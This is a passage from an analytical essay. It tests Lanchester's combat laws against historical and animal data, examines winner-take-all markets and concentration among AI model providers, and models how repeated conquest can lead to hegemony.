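Lanchester's equations make it easy to calculate how much a side loses by dividing its forces. Suppose a force of 3.2 units meets ten forces of 1 unit each, one after another, and all the fighters are equally good. Under the square law, each fight reduces the square of the large force's size by 1, starting from 3.2², or 10.24. The large force has 2.29 units left after five fights, 1.11 after nine and 0.49 after the tenth, so it beats all of them. If the ten fight together, their strength is 10², or 100, compared with the large force's 10.24. They destroy it and keep about 9.5 of their ten units.

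Under Lanchester's square law, a force must be more than √N times the size of each of N equal opponents to beat them one at a time, and more than N times the size of each to beat them together. A force of 3.2 units can therefore beat ten one-unit opponents in turn. Under the linear law, the same force would destroy three and lose to the fourth, and it would need more than 10 units to beat all ten, whether they came separately or together.

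The force of 3.2 has almost no margin, however. If two of the ten join up, the sum of the squares rises from 10 to 12, and the large force runs out before it has beaten everyone. Similarly, a state with 15 units that attacks three neighbours with 10 units each beats two of them but reaches the third with only 5 units left. The calculation assumes that nobody comes to help during a fight and that neither side rebuilds between fights. The equations don't cover whether rivals have a reason to combine.

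### Tests on individual battles

Analysts often test the laws with a more general pair of equations, in which exponents p and q govern how much a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers and on its own:

dx/dt = −a·x^q·y^p

dy/dt = −b·y^q·x^p

Numbers then enter fighting strength with an exponent of 1 + p − q.

| Law | p | q | A side's losses depend on | Exponent on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
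| Square | 1 | 0 | the enemy's numbers | 2 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | both sides' numbers | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | its own numbers | 0 |

Under the logarithmic law, each side loses a fixed fraction of its own force per day, as it might from disease or from heavy shelling that hits whoever is there. If the fighters are equally good, a force of 1,100 facing 1,000 keeps its 1.1 to 1 advantage for as long as the battle lasts.

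The best evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in early 1945. In 1954, J. H. Engel fitted the law to the battle, and *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the work with modern methods. The Americans started with 54,000 troops and received 19,000 more within the first week. The Japanese had 21,500 and fought almost to the last man.

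Engel's figures imply that each Japanese soldier put 0.054 Americans out of action per day and each American 0.011 Japanese, so the defenders were about five times as effective per soldier. Under the square law they still lose, because even the first 54,000 Americans outnumbered them 2.5 to 1, and the square of that ratio, 6.3, is greater than their fivefold advantage in effectiveness. Engel's curve fits the number of active American troops very closely, with an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit.

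Much of this agreement would have appeared under other laws too. Stymfal got an R² of 0.90 with the linear law and 0.94 with the logarithmic law, and found that a wide range of exponents gave more than 0.99. There are no daily figures for Japanese losses, so each model could be fitted using whatever path of losses worked best between the known start and end. *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1989) also reports the criticism that Engel tested the model on the same data he had used to estimate its coefficients. The history of the battle also fits the theory poorly. According to Stymfal, American troops who were busy in the south during the first four days would not have helped in the north, because the front had no room for them.

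The square law does worse where daily records exist for both sides. Stymfal reviews the studies that use these records. Jerome Bracken found that the linear law best fitted the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944, but Ronald Fricker reanalysed the campaign and found that neither of Lanchester's laws fitted well. Fricker's best model had p = 0 and q = 3, which would make extra troops a handicap. John Dinges also found that the linear law fitted best for the 1943 tank battle at Kursk. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes studied both battles and concluded that no basic law fitted well or consistently beat the others. The square law also failed to fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War, even when Dean Hartley and Robert Helmbold let effectiveness change between three phases of the fighting.

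The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed…* lists nine tests on land combat, none of which could establish the square law, and notes that Lanchester himself did not think the law should apply there. The count overstates the evidence, since the tests cover only four sets of fighting: the Italian campaign, the Ardennes, Kursk and Inchon–Seoul. The institute is also not a neutral judge, because it has its own combat model. However, outside researchers did most of the tests, and they also failed to establish the square law.

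Johnson studied mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center, where conditions should have favoured the square law. The desert gives clear lines of sight, and training devices show when a shot has counted as a kill, so troops can move straight on to the next target. But Johnson found that an exponential law, in which a side's losses depend on its own size, was more appropriate. Johnson favours suppression as the explanation. Soldiers under fire take cover and stop shooting, and units don't spread their fire evenly over the enemy, so adding troops does not add firepower in proportion.

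A proper test on the war in Ukraine would need daily strengths and losses for both armies, which both governments have largely kept secret.

### Tests across many battles

Researchers can also compare many battles to see whether larger armies inflict more losses than they suffer. They plot the ratio of enemy losses to own losses against the ratio of own numbers to enemy numbers, both on logarithmic scales. The square law predicts a slope of about 1, the linear law 0, and the logarithmic law −1. Adding 1 to the slope gives the exponent on numbers.

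Daniel Willard did this in 1962 for battles between 1618 and 1905, and found slopes between −0.27 and −0.87. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, did the same for 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944 and found a slope of −0.59. The larger army usually lost more men relative to its enemy, the opposite of what the square law predicts. Fain then replaced the ratio of numbers with a ratio of combat power, an index that accounts for weapons, terrain, weather and sometimes morale, and the slope rose to 0.47.

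Studies of the American Civil War show a similar difference between counting men and counting effective strength. Herbert Weiss found in 1966, as Johnson recounts, that the side with more men tended to have relatively low losses in small battles, as the square law predicts, but relatively high losses in battles with more than 15,000 troops on both sides. In *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (2021), Kirkpatrick counted only the troops who were effectively engaged and found that the ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of numbers, which fits the square law.

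| Battles | Measure of strength | Exponent implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1618–1905 (Willard) | Soldiers | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Italy, 1943–44 (Fain) | Soldiers | 0.4 |
| Italy, 1943–44 (Fain) | Combat power | 1.5 |
| American Civil War (Kirkpatrick) | Soldiers effectively engaged | 2 |

These figures suggest that the square law may be roughly right about the fighters who actually get to fight, but a bad guide to the effect of total numbers. Kirkpatrick concludes that the number of units matters less than their ability to get into action. That limits the law's use for prediction, because it is hard to know before a battle how many will get into action. In Fain's estimates, the ratio of numbers also accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in relative losses, and combat power for only about 9 per cent.

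In *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)*, a US Army study, Helmbold and Khan (1986) examined the simpler question of whether the larger side wins. They analysed 601 battles fought between 1600 and 1973 and called the ratio of forces an "unsatisfactory and inadequate predictor of victory". Two other measures did much better, but both are calculated from casualties, so a commander could not use them in advance. The data had serious flaws. They recorded over 400 missing, doubtful or inconsistent entries, and suspected that errors explained why some battles from World War II onwards did not fit the general pattern. Their finding agrees with Hwang's low estimate of 0.70 for seventeenth-century battles, which also came from counting soldiers.

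Rubio-Campillo (2016), in *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, compared four models on more than 1,000 battles between 1620 and 1905. For each of four periods, Rubio-Campillo ran every model a million times with different values for the relative quality of the two armies, and kept the runs that came closest to the recorded casualties. A version of the logarithmic law in which tired armies become less effective fit best in all four periods. No run of the square law was close enough to be kept, even under the loosest standard. Its fit did not improve after 1861 either, although longer-range weapons should have made it easier to concentrate fire. Each simulated battle stopped once one side reached its recorded losses, so the study tests how losses were divided, not who won.

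### Tests on animals

Biologists have used the square law to explain why some ants rely on huge numbers of small workers. Ants are convenient for testing the law because an experimenter can choose the numbers and the battlefield. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023), Lymbery, Webber and Didham set a fixed number of strong Australian meat ants against increasing numbers of weaker Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died in complex arenas than in simple ones. Lymbery explains in CSIRO's *Ant wars* that a large army has more trouble surrounding its opponents in tunnels or difficult terrain.

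This is good evidence that open ground makes numbers more valuable, because the researchers controlled the conditions, but it does not show that fighting strength grows with the square of numbers. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat* reports a less clear result from an experiment with fire ants. For colonies with many small workers, fighting in tunnels instead of in the open made no significant difference to how many died.

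A larger group may also find it harder to act together. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews studies of conflicts between animal groups and finds that the larger group usually wins. In vervet monkeys, however, larger groups were more spread out, and spread-out groups were less likely to win. As in Kirkpatrick's Civil War battles, some of the larger side's extra members seem to have been in the wrong place to help.

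### Why the results conflict

Terrain limits how many troops can fight at once. The CHASE data record 32,000 Americans attacking 2,685 Japanese on a front 1.8 kilometres wide in the last phase of Iwo Jima. Helmbold and Khan asked whether the attackers could have engaged all their troops in so little space. If they could not, the recorded ratio of twelve to one overstates the ratio of troops actually fighting. This is less of a problem in small battles, which may be why Weiss found the square law's pattern only in them.

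Most armies also retreat long before they are wiped out, and the laws are hard to tell apart early in a battle. Suppose 1,100 soldiers fight 1,000 until the smaller side has lost 100 and retreats. The larger side loses 90 under the square law and 100 under the linear law, a difference that a small error in the casualty reports could hide. If they fought to the finish, the larger side would have 458 survivors under the square law and 100 under the linear law. Iwo Jima was unusual because the defenders did not retreat.

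Outnumbered generals usually fight only when they have better troops or a strong position, which can hide the effect of numbers altogether. This may explain why Fain's slope changed sign once the measure allowed for weapons and terrain. For the same reason, the historical results don't prove that an army could safely halve its size.

The available data may also be biased against the square law. *Lanchester combat models* argues that the law assumes constant slaughter without tactics, conditions in which people are unlikely to keep accurate daily records. Good records are more likely to come from a series of small engagements, and the law does not apply to such a series as a whole. This is a fair defence of the model as a description of certain fights, but it does not help an analyst predict a war, since wars consist mostly of small engagements.

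### Variants that weaken the square law

In guerrilla war, one side can often see the enemy and the other can't. Seymour Deitchman modelled this in 1962 by giving the guerrillas aimed fire and the regular army unaimed fire. If G is the number of soldiers and I the number of guerrillas, then

dG/dt = −a·I

dI/dt = −b·G·I

and the two sides are evenly matched when b·G²/2 = a·I. Suppose each guerrilla hits 0.1 soldiers a day, while each soldier firing into an area with 100 guerrillas hits 0.001. It then takes about 1,400 soldiers to match the 100 guerrillas. The army's numbers still enter squared, but hiding makes its fire so ineffective that it needs an enormous advantage. The guerrillas' own numbers count only once, because a larger band is easier to hit. Fain found tentative signs of this pattern in attacks on fortified positions, where the attackers' losses fitted the square law better and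 the defenders' losses the linear law. Later work such as *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025) adds collateral damage to models of this kind.

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons consider diminishing returns to ganging up. A second attacker may help a lot against a single opponent, but a tenth may have little room to fight. In one of their examples, attackers reach half of their maximum killing rate when they outnumber the enemy three to one. A side half as large as its opponent then needs 2.8 times the individual effectiveness to match it, compared with 4 times under the square law. A side a quarter as large needs about 7.4 times, compared with 16. Diminishing returns therefore matter most for very large advantages, the kind that would let a single actor overwhelm everyone else.

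With three or more sides, the result depends on whom each one attacks. Kress, Lin and MacKay (2018), in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, keep the assumption of aimed fire but let each side divide its fire among the others as it likes. Each side tries to maximize its own survivors and minimize its enemies'. They prove that either one side is strong enough to beat all the others combined, and does so, or the war goes on until everyone is destroyed.

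When all fighters are equally effective, a side must be larger than all its opponents combined to dominate. The force of 3.2 units that could defeat ten opponents one after another therefore cannot win if all eleven fight at once. If it gets close to winning, the others have a reason to turn their fire on it, even without a prior alliance. Small advantages do not grow into hegemony in this model, but the resulting balance leaves no survivors.

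Kress and colleagues suggested cautiously that the war in Syria fitted this pattern and would continue towards mutual destruction unless an outside power such as Russia made one side dominant. The Assad government in fact collapsed in December 2024, when much of its army stopped fighting during a rebel offensive that lasted less than two weeks. Attrition models leave out this kind of collapse. The theorem also assumes that every side can reach every other. If distance or surprise lets the leader fight its rivals one at a time, the lower threshold of √N applies again.

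### When to use the square law

The square law is a reasonable approximation when nearly all the units on both sides can reach each other from the start, see their targets and switch to new ones as soon as a target falls. Ships, aircraft or drones in the open come closer to meeting these conditions than armies do. Both sides also have to keep fighting through heavy losses, without reinforcements large enough to change the result. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* cites doubts about whether troops can choose new targets so freely once a battle has begun, so the switching condition is hard to meet even when visibility is good.

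An analyst should choose a lower exponent when part of the larger force is waiting in reserve or stuck behind a narrow front, when targets are hidden, or when a side's losses rise with its own size because a crowded force is easier to hit. In a contest between companies or computer programs, it helps to ask first what an attack removes from the other side. If a failed attempt only wastes time, the contest has no attrition, and a contest function will usually describe it better than Lanchester's laws.

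In doubtful cases, the exponent should be treated as unknown. The table shows how much the results depend on it. Every column except the third assumes equally good fighters.

| Exponent on numbers | Survivors of 1,100 against 1,000 | Effectiveness that a side half as large needs | Force needed to beat ten forces of 1 separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 times | 10 |
| 1.5 | 287 | 2.8 times | 4.6 |
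| 2 | 458 | 4 times | 3.2 |

With an exponent of 1.5, the force of 3.2 beats only five of its ten opponents. Anyone arguing that one actor could defeat many rivals one at a time therefore needs evidence about both how many units that actor has and how many of them can fight at once.

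## Winner-take-all markets

A small edge can bring one company nearly all the customers or income in a market, even though companies seldom destroy each other's capability as armies do. Economists call such markets winner-take-all. Frank and Cook, in *Winner-Take-All Markets*, define them as markets in which the top performers earn vastly more than even close competitors. This can happen because the best seller can cheaply serve everyone, because rewards go by rank, or because a product gets better as more people adopt it.

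### A slightly better product for everyone

In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained the incomes of superstars. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, summarises the theory as saying that stars are more talented than less successful artists, but that the gap in success is far larger than the gap in talent. The theory requires that customers do not regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and that serving an extra customer costs the seller little.

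Suppose a million people would each pay up to $11 to hear the best singer and $10 to hear the second best. If both can only sing live, in halls with 1,000 seats, both sell out, and the best singer earns $11,000 a night and the second best $10,000. Now suppose they sell recordings, which cost almost nothing to copy, and each listener wants only one. The second singer cuts their price almost to zero, but the best singer can still sell to everyone at just under $1, so the best singer earns nearly $1 million and the second earns nothing.

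How much the winner earns still depends on the size of its edge. If the best recording were worth only $10.10 to listeners, the best singer would still sell to all of them, but at just under 10 cents each, for a total of about $100,000. A seller can therefore take a whole market and earn little if a rival is nearly as good and can also supply everyone.

Cheaper copying can create a winner-take-all market. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* describes a model by Michele Boldrin and David Levine in which better copying technology at first raises everyone's wages at the same rate. Further improvements crowd out the least efficient sellers until the superstar has the entire market.

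Adler doubts that stars need to be more talented at all. People enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can discuss it with others, so they gain by following whoever is already popular. If that is right, a star's income is poor evidence of even a small edge in ability.

### Rewards by rank

Frank and Cook emphasise that rewards in these markets depend on relative performance. Robert Frank gives the example of the tennis player Steffi Graf. In April 1993 an attacker stabbed her main rival, Monica Seles, who then had to stop competing. Graf earned considerably more over the next year, although her own play had changed little. Rewards can depend on relative performance even without cheap copying, as when a company has only one chief executive or a building needs only one architect.

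Suppose two architects compete for a $1 million commission and one is 10 per cent better. If the contest follows the ratio form with m = 1, the better architect wins 52 per cent of the time. Over many such competitions, they would average about $524,000 and $476,000 per competition, but each competition pays the winner $1 million and the loser nothing. An observer who sees only one result could easily conclude that the winner was far more capable.

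Competing for rank can also waste money. If two competing architects each spend $100,000 on better drawings and their drawings improve by the same percentage, their chances of winning stay the same and each is $100,000 poorer. *The Winner-Take-All Society* compares agreements that limit this spending, such as steroid bans in sport, to arms control.

Employers sometimes choose to reward workers by rank. Lazear and Rosen (1981) showed that paying workers by rank can give them the same efficient incentives as paying them by output, provided the workers are indifferent to risk. Whoever sets the prizes can also make them more equal without changing anyone's ability.

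### Lock-in

A product may also become more valuable because other people have already chosen it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, where a railway gains more from a gauge if more of its connecting lines use the same one. A technology can also improve as engineers learn from its users.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled how one of two technologies can take over a market. There are two types of buyer, who arrive in random order and choose once. Suppose half the buyers value technology A at $4.50 more than technology B, and the other half value B at $4.50 more than A. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds $1 to its value for everyone who comes later. At first, people buy the technology they naturally prefer. But once A is five buyers ahead, even those who naturally prefer B get more from A, and everyone buys A from then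 on. The same happens for B if it gets five ahead.

Each system has an even chance of winning, and the market locks in after 25 buyers on average. If A improves by $1 for everyone, it needs a lead of only four buyers to win, while B needs a lead of six. A then wins 60 per cent of the time, and B, though worse, wins the other 40. If the systems are equally good but A starts with three customers, A wins 80 per cent of the time, so a few early customers can matter more than quality.

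A small subsidy to the losing technology has no effect after lock-in, because the gap widens with each purchase. Arthur warns that a large subsidy could drive out the leading technology. A government that wants both technologies to survive therefore has a better chance if it acts early.

One of Arthur's examples is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists kept using after the mechanical problem it solved had disappeared. Other economists have disputed that it is much worse than the alternatives. The model assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. A company with a better product could sell below cost to get early customers, so it would win more often than the example suggests. But a company with a worse product and more money could do the same. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) finds that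 lock-in can become more likely when buyers try to predict what others will choose.

### Market shares as a contest function

Economists often predict market shares with the logit formula. If vᵢ is what product i is worth to an average buyer, minus its price, then its share is

sᵢ = exp(vᵢ/σ) / [exp(v₁/σ) + exp(v₂/σ) + … + exp(vₙ/σ)]

where σ measures how much buyers differ in taste. This is the difference form of the contest function, with v as capability and k = 1/σ. Taste plays the part that luck plays in other contests. Each buyer has personal likings that add to or subtract from v, and buys whichever product comes out highest.

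A given lead in quality brings a larger market share when buyers differ less. The table shows the leader's share when its product is worth $10 more than each rival's and all prices are the same.

| Spread of taste (σ) | Share against one rival | Share against nine equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 55% | 12% |
| $10 | 73% | 23% |
| $2 | over 99% | 94% |

Any rival can cancel the leader's advantage by charging $10 less. The formula gives wrong results when a new product closely resembles an existing one, as it does when election candidates share a platform.

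How buyers choose also affects steepness. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503, OpenAI's had 1,481 and DeepSeek's had 1,424, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Under the Elo formula, these ratings imply that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's 53 per cent of the time and to DeepSeek's 61 per cent.

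If users picked the better answer separately for each request, these companies would have fairly similar shares. But suppose a business tries two models on 101 independent requests and buys only the one that wins more of them. It would choose Anthropic over OpenAI about 74 per cent of the time and over DeepSeek about 99 per cent of the time. When buyers choose one supplier for many tasks, the same lead in quality wins a larger share of the market, just as a stronger player is more likely to win a match of many rounds than a single round.

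### What stops a market from tipping

Using several suppliers weakens all three mechanisms, because a customer who chooses the leader can still buy from others. Differences in what customers need also help keep a market divided. Arthur describes how two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked well only with a narrow range of cotton, while the mule could spin more kinds.

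Increasing returns may also run out. In the example of systems A and B, if only the first four buyers of each system add to its value, popularity can add at most $4. That is less than the $4.50 by which buyers prefer their favourite, so the market never locks in.

Capacity limits protect weaker sellers, just as the 1,000-seat halls protect weaker singers. AI models are easy to copy, but running them takes chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A company with the best model may therefore have to turn customers away or charge more, which leaves business for the others.

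Cheaper copying means the leader can serve more of the market if it lowers the cost of reproducing the leader's own product, but it shrinks the leader's edge if it makes that product cheaper for rivals to imitate. Falling prices help weaker sellers when a cheap product becomes good enough for buyers, but they also let the leader sell its better product to people who could not afford it before.

### Concentration and switching in AI

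The AI market has become less concentrated since 2023, although a few companies still have most of it. Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together had 69 per cent of the generative AI market at the end of 2023. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while the Chinese company DeepSeek went from zero to 13 per cent within 18 months.

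The same paper measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Two companies with equal shares give an index of 5,000, and five give 2,000. The AI market's index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. The paper classifies the 2026 market as moderately concentrated, but the 2023 US merger guidelines classify any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

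Businesses have changed their spending even faster. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12 to 40 per cent, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 per cent. These figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so their exact sizes deserve some caution. Still, they are hard to reconcile with customers being locked in to the first company to succeed. They fit a steep winning curve fairly well, since customers who care a lot about small differences will also switch quickly when another company takes the lead.

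Only 11 per cent of teams at these businesses changed provider in a year, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. The paper concludes that businesses usually add AI providers instead of replacing them. In a growing market, a provider can therefore lose much of its market share without losing many customers.

*Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models, from January to April 2025. Developers adopted new models quickly, and demand for them settled within a few weeks. Some releases took more use from existing models, and others did more to expand the market. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers probably switch more readily than most.

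Concentration also varies by task, which an average for the whole market can hide. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data for 2025, finds that a small number of companies dominate translation, programming, and legal and health-related tasks.

Korinek and Vipra give several reasons why the market could still tip. Training a leading model is a large fixed cost, and they cite an estimate that spending on computing power for such models has roughly tripled each year. Suppose training costs each company $1 billion a year and the market brings in $10 billion a year after running costs. At most ten companies can then cover their training costs. If those costs triple each year while the market doubles, the limit falls to six companies after one year, four after two and two after three. The limit falls only if training costs grow faster than the market, and Korinek and Vipra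 are unsure which will grow faster.

They think network effects are weaker for AI chatbots than for social media, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. User data can improve a model, but if the returns to extra data diminish quickly, that can help companies that are behind. They worry more that a company with better models can use them to develop the next ones faster, which is close to what Zuckerberg concedes.

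### Prices and open-weight models

Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought competition between AI companies was close to the textbook case in which rivals with nearly identical products undercut each other until prices barely cover running costs. Evidence from 2026 still shows many close substitutes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, listed models from six companies that scored between 59 and 61 on its Intelligence Index and cost between $0.55 and $1.23 per task.

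The range is much wider when it includes cheaper models. On a newer version of the index, Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026) gives the Anthropic model a score of 65. Artificial Analysis's *Meta* gives Meta's Muse Wonder 44 at $6.95 per task and its Muse Ember 36 at $0.14, about a fiftieth of the cost. Wonder is worth buying over Ember only if its better work is worth at least $6.81 more per task. That may be true for a difficult programming job but not for sorting customer emails, so both models can sell. As with Elo ratings, the ratio between two of these scores does not measure a model's edge in a contest.

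Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months it cost about 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. It also cites work in which costs fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on another, so the rate depends heavily on the task.

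According to these figures, many more people can soon afford the same performance, but a price cut for everyone doesn't change how much one person can buy relative to another. That relative difference matters little for translating a menu, where a cheap model is good enough. It matters more in a lawsuit, where a model that was excellent last year may not be good enough if the other side has a better one.

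Imitation should make a lead harder to keep. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, stay fairly close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57 on the older version of the Artificial Analysis index, against 61 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.

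Customers have been slow to adopt open models despite their lower prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter in mid-2025, in which open models reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance at about a sixth of the price, yet closed models handled about 80 per cent of the text. Switching costs explain part of this, because businesses have built up chat histories, software connections and access rules around their current models.

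A 10 per cent gap in performance may also be worth more than it sounds. If a closed model succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and an open one on 81 per cent, the open model fails nearly twice as often. If a person has to find and correct each failure, the closed model could be cheaper overall even at six times the price.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Alex Tabarrok (2026) adds that leading companies also keep cutting the cost of any given level of performance, so open models threaten them less than it seems. Use is also concentrated among the open models, even though they are freely distributed. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026) examined a sample in which the three most popular open-weight models received 70 per cent of the requests.

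### From market share to power

A seller with a dominant market share has most of the customers for now, but it does not control its rivals, who still have their own staff, equipment and products. In the recording example, the best singer earns all the income but is only 10 per cent better than the rival. That edge would be the same in a singing competition between them, unless the best singer had spent the income on improving.

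Steep rewards can turn a tiny difference in ability or luck into an enormous difference in income. People often mistake this inequality for evidence of political or military dominance. High earners can spend their money on lobbyists or advertising, but how much power this brings depends on a separate contest with its own contest function. A film star who earns a thousand times as much as most actors cannot stop them from working, and a company with 90 per cent of a country's market for AI still has to obey that country's courts and police.

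A large market share is easier to turn into power if customers or rivals depend on something the seller can withhold. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. A company in that position can influence which AI developers are able to compete. They also worried that Microsoft could cripple OpenAI, because it was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI has since made large agreements with other providers, including Oracle and Amazon, so its dependence was not permanent. The time it takes to find another supplier therefore matters as much as the current supplier's market share.

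A successful AI company can also spend its income on becoming more capable. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The same chips can serve customers or train better models, so an AI company can turn income into future capability more directly than a singer can with royalties. A rich company can also remove a rival by hiring its staff. In 2024, Microsoft hired most employees of the AI company Inflection as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

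Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could do all mental work, the market for AI models would be the entire economy, and concentration in it would probably bring unprecedented power. This is plausible if customers could not quickly replace their supplier. A company that ran a fifth of the economy's essential work could then do enormous damage by switching off its systems, while a company that ran three fifths could threaten much less if its customers could move to an equally good model the same day.

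Evenly divided sales can also hide unequal capabilities. A company might sell only a fifth of the world's AI services while keeping a much better model for its own research, hacking or political planning. Its market share would not reveal this advantage, because market share measures only sales.

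## Repeated contests in which the winner keeps the spoils

A ruler who loses a war may lose the land, taxes and soldiers needed for the next one, and the winner may gain them. *Capture* is the share of a loser's resources that the winner can use in its next contest. When capture is high and the contests continue, an advantage that hardly matters in a single contest can decide who ends up with all the resources.

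### A small edge over many rounds

The simplest example is gambler's ruin, a standard problem in probability theory. Two players have 50 units each and bet one unit per round until one of them holds all 100. If the favoured player wins each round with probability p, and each player can afford to lose n bets in a row, the odds that the favoured player ends up with everything are

(p / (1 − p))ⁿ

With a 52 per cent chance per round, the odds that the favoured player takes everything are (0.52/0.48)⁵⁰, or about 55 to 1, which is a probability of about 98 per cent. The game lasts about 1,200 rounds on average, which gives luck time to even out. Larger bets shorten the game and so leave more to luck.

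| Units bet per round | Favoured player takes everything |
|---|---|
| 50 | 52% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 1 | 98% |

The edge can also make up for a much smaller starting stake. With bets of one unit, a player who wins 52 per cent of rounds but starts with 10 units against 90 takes everything 55 per cent of the time. In a fair game, the figure would be 10 per cent.

A fair game between equal players also ends with one of them holding everything, as a poker tournament does, though their equality makes it impossible to predict which one. The game lasts 2,500 rounds on average.

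### When conquest pays

In gambler's ruin the chance of winning a round never changes, but in a war captured resources usually make the winner stronger. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017) model this in *The Strategy of Conquest*. Each ruler starts with one kingdom and its resources, and a network determines which kingdoms can reach each other. In each round, a ruler picked at random either stays at peace or attacks one or more neighbours in turn, using all available resources in every fight. If that ruler chooses peace, another gets the choice. The winner of a fight takes all the loser's resources and land, including its links to new neighbours, and the loser is out of the game. The game ends when everyone chooses peace or only one ruler is left.

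The rulers look ahead and try to maximise the resources they can expect to hold at the end. They do not decide how much to arm. A ruler with x units who attacks one with y ends up with either x + y or nothing, so in the ratio form the expected holding after the fight is

(x + y) · xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

At m = 1 this equals x, so on average neither side gains from fighting. Dziubiński and colleagues call a contest function *rich-rewarding* if the stronger side expects to gain, which happens when m is above 1, and *poor-rewarding* if the weaker side does, which happens when m is below 1. The table shows a fight between rulers with 60 and 40 units.

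| m | Stronger side's chance of winning | Its expected holding | Weaker side's expected holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 69% | 69 | 31 |

Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear empirical evidence on which case applies to war. Hwang's two estimates fall on either side of the threshold, but they come from battles. The fights in this model are whole wars, for which the estimates may be too low. The lower estimate therefore doesn't show that conquest was a bad bet for strong seventeenth-century states.

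In the difference form, contests are poor-rewarding while the rivals' resources are below 1/k and rich-rewarding above it. With k = 0.04, the dividing line is 25 units. A ruler with 10 units who fights one with 8 can expect to hold 9.4 afterwards, while a ruler with 100 who fights one with 80 can expect to hold 124. Multiplying everyone's resources by ten makes the stronger side more likely to win, and can also turn its expected loss from fighting into an expected gain.

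### Why exponents above 1 lead to hegemony

The exponent also determines whether it is better to attack now or later. Suppose a ruler with 40 units faces two rivals with 30 each. The ruler can attack them one after the other, or wait until one has conquered the other and then fight the survivor, who has 60. At m = 2, attacking now succeeds 54 per cent of the time and waiting succeeds 31 per cent. At m = 0.5, attacking now succeeds 32 per cent of the time and waiting 45 per cent.

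Dziubiński and colleagues use this to prove that a rich-rewarding contest function leads to hegemony in any connected network, one where a chain of links joins every pair of kingdoms. The richest ruler can attack the others in turn and expects to gain from every fight, being stronger than each opponent when they meet. The other rulers foresee that if they wait, they will face a larger enemy, so even the poorest prefers to attack at once. As long as three or more rulers remain, all of them want to fight, and the wars stop only when one ruler has everything.

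The richest ruler is not always the likely winner, because position also matters. A ruler with 8 units can conquer a neighbour with 5 and then, with 13, beat one with 12. A ruler with 10 units whose neighbours all have 12 has no weaker neighbour to conquer first. As m becomes very large, the second kind of ruler has almost no chance of becoming the hegemon, while every ruler of the first kind has at least a 1 in N chance, where N is the number of rulers.

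This makes moving first very valuable, partly because the model lets a ruler attack everyone in turn while the others do nothing. Dziubiński and colleagues also studied a version that gives rivals time to react by allowing only one attack per turn. In their examples with m = 8, the richest ruler did much better than before. They then tried 200,000 random cases with ten rulers and exponents from 2 to 32, and every one still ended in hegemony.

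### Why peace is possible below 1

When m is below 1, the weaker side gains from a single fight, but it would rather wait for others to fight first. Peace can then last if everyone fears that one war will lead to more.

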